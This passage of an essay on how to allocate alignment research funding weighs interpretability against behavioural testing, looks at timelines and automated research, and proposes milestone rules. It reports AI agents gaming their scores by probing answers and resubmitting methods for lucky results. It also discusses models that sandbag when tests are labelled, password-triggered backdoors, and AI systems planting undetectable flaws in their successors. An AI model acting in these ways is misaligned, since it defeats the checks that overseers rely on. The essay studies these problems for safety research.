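In May 2026, ARC reported a result for the simplest case in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026). The method estimates a network's average output without running the network. It tracks the distribution of possible inputs through the layers, calculating how each layer's weights transform it. For wide networks, the estimates were more accurate than those from sampling with the same amount of computing.

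The networks in this test were untrained multilayer perceptrons with random weights, which are simpler than transformers. Hilton compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the accompanying paper, conjectures that a calculation of this kind can match any other estimation method, as long as it can use the network's training history. If so, outsiders with only the finished weights may be unable to do this calculation.

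Even a perfect estimate would only give the probability of failure on a stated distribution of inputs. Misbehavior triggered by a ten-token password adds almost nothing to the failure rate on ordinary traffic, so the search over D would have to find the password. ARC's approach could make the risk of accidental catastrophe very low, which would be enough for most decisions even though it wouldn't prove that no bad input exists.

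### Too much detail for a person to hold

A commenter on Gao's essay argues that full human understanding is impossible because the world is very detailed and models absorb much of that detail. Gao's side could answer that people need only look up the part relevant to a given question, but the commenter argues that to be sure of the answer, they would also have to show that no structure elsewhere in the network overturns it, which would again require dealing with all the detail. Gao and colleagues concede a similar limit to their own method, since they expect circuits for complex behavior in capable models to be enormous and think some of that behavior may have no simple description.

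AI agents can do much of the reading, as they did for Goodfire's neurons. People would then have to trust the agents' summaries, which they could test by intervening on the network, as they do with a person's explanation. More agents would not help if no compact explanation exists.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* grants that nobody will understand a model down to every neuron, and doubts that anyone needs to. An engineer can judge whether a bridge is stable without tracking the crystals in its steel, because small-scale events affect the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities such as strain and heat. If networks separate in the same way, deception would be a large-scale behavior, and checking each token for it might take little compute. The paper calls this story plausible but gives it less than even odds. The story is also more convincing for ordinary deception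 than for a backdoor, because a backdoor is a small mechanism designed to have large effects.

### Parts that compensate for one another

When researchers use ablation, they assume that the rest of the network carries on as before after they remove a part. But later parts sometimes make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. If a part adds 3 points to an answer's score and other parts add 2 points when it is gone, ablation measures an effect of only 1. Some attention heads, called negative heads, lower the score of the answer the model is about to give, so removing one can make the model look better. The same commenter cites both effects as reasons for becoming less optimistic about approximate explanations.

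The faithfulness test avoids part of this problem because it freezes everything outside the circuit at once, so nothing there can compensate. But it can also miss a backup mechanism that is inactive while the main one works. Someone trying to rule out misbehavior has to find the backup too, since training might remove the main mechanism and leave the backup in place.

Gao and colleagues found a mild case of this in the bracket circuit, where one layer amplified a signal written by an earlier layer. They removed the amplifier and scaled up the original signal to compensate. To check that the amplifier did nothing else important, they replaced its output throughout the model's training text with a fixed multiple of the earlier signal plus a constant. The loss rose by less than a fifth as much as when they deleted the output. They warn that careless rescaling of this kind can hide a second function.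 Compensation therefore makes explanations slower to verify, but researchers can detect it if they look, at least in small models.

### Flaws that someone has hidden on purpose

Cryptography implies that someone could, in principle, build a flaw into a network that no feasible inspection would find. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that such a network could exist, but points out that training produces only the kinds of algorithm that networks can learn. Similarly, no general method can verify every possible program, but engineers have verified important ones, including versions of operating systems.

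This is a good reply for flaws that arise by accident in training, because nobody designed them to be hard to find. It is much weaker against a skilled insider, or a capable AI system that helps to train its successor, because either could deliberately choose an undetectable flaw. Developers who worry about such sabotage have to control who can change the training data, the code and the weights, since inspecting the finished model may not reveal it.

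## Deciding where the next researcher and dollar should go

A way to rule out hidden misbehavior would be worth far more than one more test or audit, but it is the result least likely to arrive in time. Funders face this trade-off throughout alignment research, and a simple model helps show what the choice depends on.

### A model of the choice

The value of a line of research is roughly

value = payoff × chance of success × chance that the result arrives before it is needed

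The payoff is how much a success would reduce the risk from misbehaving AI. A result has to arrive before the decision it would inform, such as whether to release a system that could cause a catastrophe.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Line A would produce a better test for one kind of failure. It pays 10, has a 0.6 chance of success and takes one year. Line B would produce a way to rule out hidden misbehavior. It pays 100, has a 0.1 chance of success and takes six years. If there is a 0.9 chance that at least one year remains, and s is the chance that at least six years remain, then

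A = 10 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 5.4
B = 100 × 0.1 × s = 10s

B is better only if s is above 0.54. If time has a 10% chance of running out each year, s is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so the two lines are almost tied.

Doubling B's payoff would lower the threshold from 0.54 to 0.27, and nobody can estimate such a payoff to within a factor of two. The model is therefore too imprecise to settle the decision, but two people can use it to find where they disagree, which may be only about dates and not about the research.

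The example assumes that both lines cost the same in total, and it compares the value of whole lines of research. The value of adding a researcher depends on how much that person raises the chance of success. Suppose a 51st person on A would raise its chance from 0.600 to 0.602, while a third person on B would raise its chance from 0.100 to 0.105. The extra person is then worth about 0.02 on A and 0.27 on B, even though the two lines are worth the same overall.

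### How much time may remain

The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It said this pace suggested a median of three years until AGI, but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research were still improving rapidly and were getting harder to measure.

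AI is also speeding up its own development. METR investigated Anthropic and found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

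The estimate is uncertain, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative.

Here is what different views about time do to the two invented lines, if the chance of running out of time is the same every year:

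| View about time | Chance one year remains | Chance six years remain | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% risk each year | 0.90 | 0.53 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Median of three years | 0.79 | 0.25 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Median of one year | 0.50 | 0.02 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

On this evidence, a funder should hesitate to put most of a budget into work that takes six years. But the median alone is a poor guide to the chance that six years remain. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to come within three years or after more than six also has a median of about three years, but gives B a 0.5 chance of being in time. Long projects are useful only if progress turns out to be slow, so a funder who takes that possibility seriously should keep some of them going.

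Lindsey's horizon of 6 to 18 months for Anthropic's interpretability team is consistent with the shorter timelines. But it is weak evidence about the date, because a company that has to investigate incidents now would choose quick projects anyway.

### Automation shortens the research and perhaps the deadline

AI agents could bring B's result forward. If they take over a fraction f of the work and do it k times as fast, B's six years become

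T = 6 × (1 − f + f/k)

If agents do half the work ten times as fast, T falls to 3.3 years. B then beats A if the chance that at least 3.3 years remain is above 0.54, which is a much easier condition to meet. If the median time remaining is three years, B's value rises from 2.5 to 4.7, just below A's 4.8. T can't fall below three years, however fast the agents are, while people still have to do the other half of the work.

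Agents would speed up A as well, but this matters less because A was already quick. They would also speed up development of the AI that the research is meant to make safe, which is a bigger problem. If that halves the median to a year and a half, B drops back to 2.2 while A is worth 3.8. Automation therefore favors long projects only if it speeds up alignment research more than the development of more capable models.

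Cotra's analysis gives one reason to think theoretical work could speed up more than model development as researchers become more productive. Developing better models takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor, so nine times the labor gives only three times the speed. Cotra guesses that researchers at Anthropic now need to be about ten times as productive to sustain a doubled pace of progress. A theoretical project that needs few experiments could in principle speed up by the full factor of ten.

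There is also reason to expect the opposite. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the full report on the Claude agents that outscored 28 safety researchers, warns that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days. Evaluating each attempted fix would then take many long runs, while developers can usually measure capabilities quickly.

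### Which program is easier to automate

Behavioral research is easier to automate for now because it has clearer metrics. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave Claude agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

(trained model − weak teacher) / (same model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

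Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the gain was within the noise. The agents also cheated in ways no researcher had predicted. For example, they changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn the correct answers.

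The later study by Chen and colleagues was broader. The agents' best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a human researcher. The agents did no better when they started from a human's idea. The comparison with people favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents kept the best of about 150 attempts. A monitor detected cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a lucky score.

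In a more realistic trial, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The result covers only the ten failures the researchers measured.

All of this depends on good tests, and AI is still poor at making them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Chen and colleagues found that fixes optimized against a single benchmark did not generalize.

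Agents can already do some white-box work too. One of Wen and colleagues' best methods, which scored 0.93, was to train a probe on the strong model's activations. Anthropic reports that in the later study, Claude used activation steering to produce cleaner training examples against sycophancy. In both cases the agents could check whether their method worked against a behavioral score. No comparable score measures whether an explanation of a network is complete, which makes representation-level theory harder to automate. The exceptions are problems with a checkable answer, such as ARC's challenge to calculate a network's accuracy from its weights.

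Both programs include work that is hard to automate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research depends on "fuzzy" judgments, which have no clear standard and which people get systematically wrong. Researchers have to judge what an evaluation that finds no problems, or a probe that detects none, implies about a much more capable model. They then have to combine many such results, which may all share a mistaken assumption.

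Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make these errors harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They support this view with argument rather than measurements, but the unforeseen cheating in Wen and colleagues' experiment is an example of the problem on a task that was easy to score. A funder who pays for a thousand automated experiments should also budget for people to check how the results fit together.

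### Training one model to explain another

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Jacob Steinhardt of the research organization Transluce proposes a way to give interpretability a score that agents can optimize. He argues that pragmatic work gives too little weight to how networks build complex computations out of simpler ones, and that ambitious work is indirect and may be impossible. He would instead train an AI assistant on a task that it can do well only by learning about another network's internals.

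Transluce's first example pairs an encoder, which compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, with a decoder, which sees only this list and predicts what the model will do. Researchers can train the pair on a huge amount of ordinary text, because they can always check a prediction against the model's actual output. They then train the pair further to answer people's questions, and a person can read the concepts that an answer relied on.

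*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, July 2026) lays out a larger plan. An oversight model would learn from many experiments on one subject model, each written as a short program. A program could change the subject's prompt, steer its activations or fine-tune it, and then measure the result. The oversight model would learn to predict some of a program's outputs from the others.

For example, one program checks whether a model deliberately underperforms on tests. It generates 20 tasks and has the model do each one with and without the label "SAFETY EVAL". Another model rates the skill of each answer from 0 to 10. If the unlabeled answers score more than 1.5 points higher on average, the program reports a gap. An investigator could ask the oversight model to suggest kinds of tasks that produce such a gap, then run the program to check those suggestions.

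Steinhardt points out that the training data can never be wrong, because running a program gives the true answer. But the program may not accurately represent the question. For example, a model might ignore an obvious label and underperform only when it detects subtler signs of a test, which this program would miss. People can confirm the problems that the oversight model finds, but they can't confirm in the same way that it found all of them. The plan could therefore make audits much more productive, but it wouldn't rule out undetected problems.

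The proposal draws on both programs, since it uses activations and fine-tuning as well as prompts and outputs. It is a reasonable bet for someone who expects AI research to get much cheaper, because more computing power and data should directly improve the assistant. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a related technique, introspection adapters, which train a model to report behaviors it learned in fine-tuning. Model organisms would be a natural way to compare this technique with the proposal.

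### The dispute over marginal impact

The formula for value assumes that researchers can estimate the payoff of their work in advance. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, challenged this assumption in a discussion of Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn, arguing that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton could not have predicted what understanding mechanics would change, especially before he had worked out the theory. Someone who considers only plans that pay off within ten years will tend to avoid such work.

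Ngo complained more broadly that much of AI safety had stopped trying to solve misalignment and settled for small reductions in risk. Ngo later said that this criticism was aimed mainly at other parts of the field and that pragmatic interpretability was more principled than most of them.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that many people really do believe incremental work can substantially reduce the risk and have not given up on something better. He added that the vast majority of progress is incremental, so anyone who thinks incremental work could succeed should generally lean toward it.

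Shah and Ngo disagree mainly about whether partial successes add up. If each better test or monitor removes some of the risk, A's payoff of 10 is real and arrives soon. If only a deep theory of intelligence can prevent a catastrophe, A's payoff is close to zero and B is worth trying even if it is unlikely to succeed. The evidence so far supports Shah for today's models, since audits and data filtering have found and reduced real flaws without such a theory. It is much less informative about systems far more capable than the people overseeing them, which are Ngo's main concern.

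The history of science is also a weaker guide than Ngo's example suggests. We remember Newton's mechanics but not most of the curiosity-driven projects that led nowhere, so the famous cases don't show how often such projects succeed. Another participant objected that curiosity had driven much of the progress in AI, and so helped create the problem. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand cognition, whereas deep learning researchers set that aside to pursue measurable scores.

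Nanda and colleagues accept part of Ngo's argument, but they expect curiosity-driven science to attract too many people anyway because researchers enjoy it most. They therefore advise the marginal researcher to move toward pragmatic work. They gave this advice in December 2025 and looked forward to a time when the approach would no longer be neglected. Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction, so the case for one more pragmatic researcher at a large company is probably weaker now, though the case elsewhere may have changed little.

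The practical disagreement may be smaller than the arguments suggest. One commenter told Gao that humans could not fully understand a network, but still wanted most of the ambitious projects in the overall portfolio because they seemed likely to give researchers new abilities and to remain useful for very different AI systems.

### The six questions compared

The second and fourth columns of this table are judgments, and the timescales assume that research speeds up only moderately.

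| Question | Stronger program | Present evidence | Plausible time to a dependable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a model misbehave in real use? | Behavioral, with white-box checks for recognized tests | Everyday failures are easy to sample; steering raised one clean score from 0% to as much as 8–9% | Now for common failures, 1–2 years for rare temptations |
| Why did it misbehave in one case? | Behavioral now, white-box increasingly | Replays showed that correcting the facts did not stop Mythos 5's attacks | Now to 18 months |
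| Does it have an objective that it hides? | Neither clearly | The best black-box tool found planted flaws in 58% of runs; natural language autoencoders helped on a harder case, but only to 12–15% | 1–3 years for a useful audit |
| What will the next round of training do? | Behavioral, through pilot runs | Forecasts from activations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with side effects | Now for short fine-tuning, 2–4 years for long reinforcement learning |
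| Which training data caused a behavior? | Both together | Removing data reduced one flaw by 84%, but many habits had no small set of source examples | Now for fine-tuning, 2–4 years for other stages |
| Can anyone rule out hidden misbehavior? | Representation-level theory | ARC could not fully explain a network with 432 weights | More than six years, if ever |

Only the last row clearly resembles line B. For the other five, a team can expect to learn something useful within about two years, so the choice between programs depends less on deadlines than on which method adds something new.

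That favors paying for evidence with different weaknesses. Suppose a safe model is five times as likely as an unsafe one to pass a behavioral test, and also five times as likely to pass a white-box probe. If the two tests' errors are independent, passing both multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 25. If the same trick fools both, passing both multiplies the odds by only 5, because the second result adds nothing. A second behavioral suite that the model also recognizes as a test would therefore add little, while a white-box check might add a lot. However, a white-box check's errors aren't automatically independent of a behavioral test's, because researchers usually choose and calibrate probes with behavioral examples.

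### Milestones and stopping rules

A funder doesn't have to commit to all six years of line B at once. Suppose there is a test after two years that B would pass with a chance of 0.9 if it is going to succeed in the end and 0.2 if it isn't. B starts with a 0.1 chance of success, so

chance of passing = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27
chance of success after passing = 0.09 / 0.27 ≈ 0.33
chance of success after failing = 0.01 / 0.73 ≈ 0.01

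A funder who stops projects that fail the test pays for an average of 2 + 0.27 × 4, about 3.1 years, instead of six. This loses only a tenth of the projects that would have succeeded, so the chance of success per year of funding is about 75% higher than without the test. These figures are invented too, but they show that an early test can be worth having even if it often passes projects that later fail.

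Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example of a well-specified milestone. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method for getting around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. By January 1, 2027, the method had to match or exceed the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic said it was moderately confident of succeeding, and it reported success in October. The milestone's main weakness as a model for funders is that Anthropic judged the result itself.

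A good milestone for behavioral testing is a forecast of failure rates in real use. Before a release, the team would predict how often the model will show each of several common failures, and after the release it would check those predictions against a sample of traffic. The baseline forecast would be the previous model's rates. If the team's predictions are no more accurate than this baseline for two releases in a row, the funder should stop paying to extend the test suite and ask for a different kind of test.

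White-box auditing tools should have to beat black-box investigators with the same budget at finding flaws that arose by accident. Eighteen months is long enough for at least one fair trial. If a tool fails, funding should end for that tool but not for all work on model internals, because the probes that beat sparse autoencoders were also white-box.

Ambitious theory needs a series of increasingly hard problems. ARC's 432-weight network is a good first problem because anyone can check a proposed solution. The next could be a network ten times as large. If a well-staffed group with access to strong AI agents can't solve the first problem in two years, the funder should reduce its support to funding only a few people with new ideas. If agents solve it in weeks, the six-year estimate for B is probably too long and the budget should grow.

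The funder should write down each rule before the work begins and have someone outside the team run the test. A missed milestone counts against the idea only if the team had the access and computing power it was promised.

### A company, a university and a public funder

A company that trains leading models should put its next researcher on work that nobody else can do. Only the company has the activations from an incident, the private conversations needed for realistic tests and the full record of how its models were trained. At present, that favors white-box monitoring and investigation, and tests built from real traffic. For failures that already have several good benchmarks, the company should buy computing time for automated researchers before it hires another person.

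Universities usually lack access to leading models but can work for years on one problem. With open models whose training data is published, such as OLMo, they can study how training shapes behavior and repeat companies' experiments. Universities are also well suited to theory and to attempts to explain small networks completely. But a doctorate takes about five years, and if the median estimate of the time remaining is three years, the chance that five years remain is about 0.3. A student should therefore choose a project that will produce something useful in the first two years, even if its final goal is further away.

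A public funder can pay for things that benefit everyone but that no company has much reason to provide, such as fully open models, access for independent evaluators, and a shared collection of models with accidental flaws. Companies already have strong reasons to fund work that helps with their next release, so public money probably adds more to long-term theory than company money would. The funder can limit the risk by making small first grants and giving large follow-ups to teams that pass a test. It should also decide quickly, because under the three-year median, each year of delay reduces the value of any project by about a fifth.
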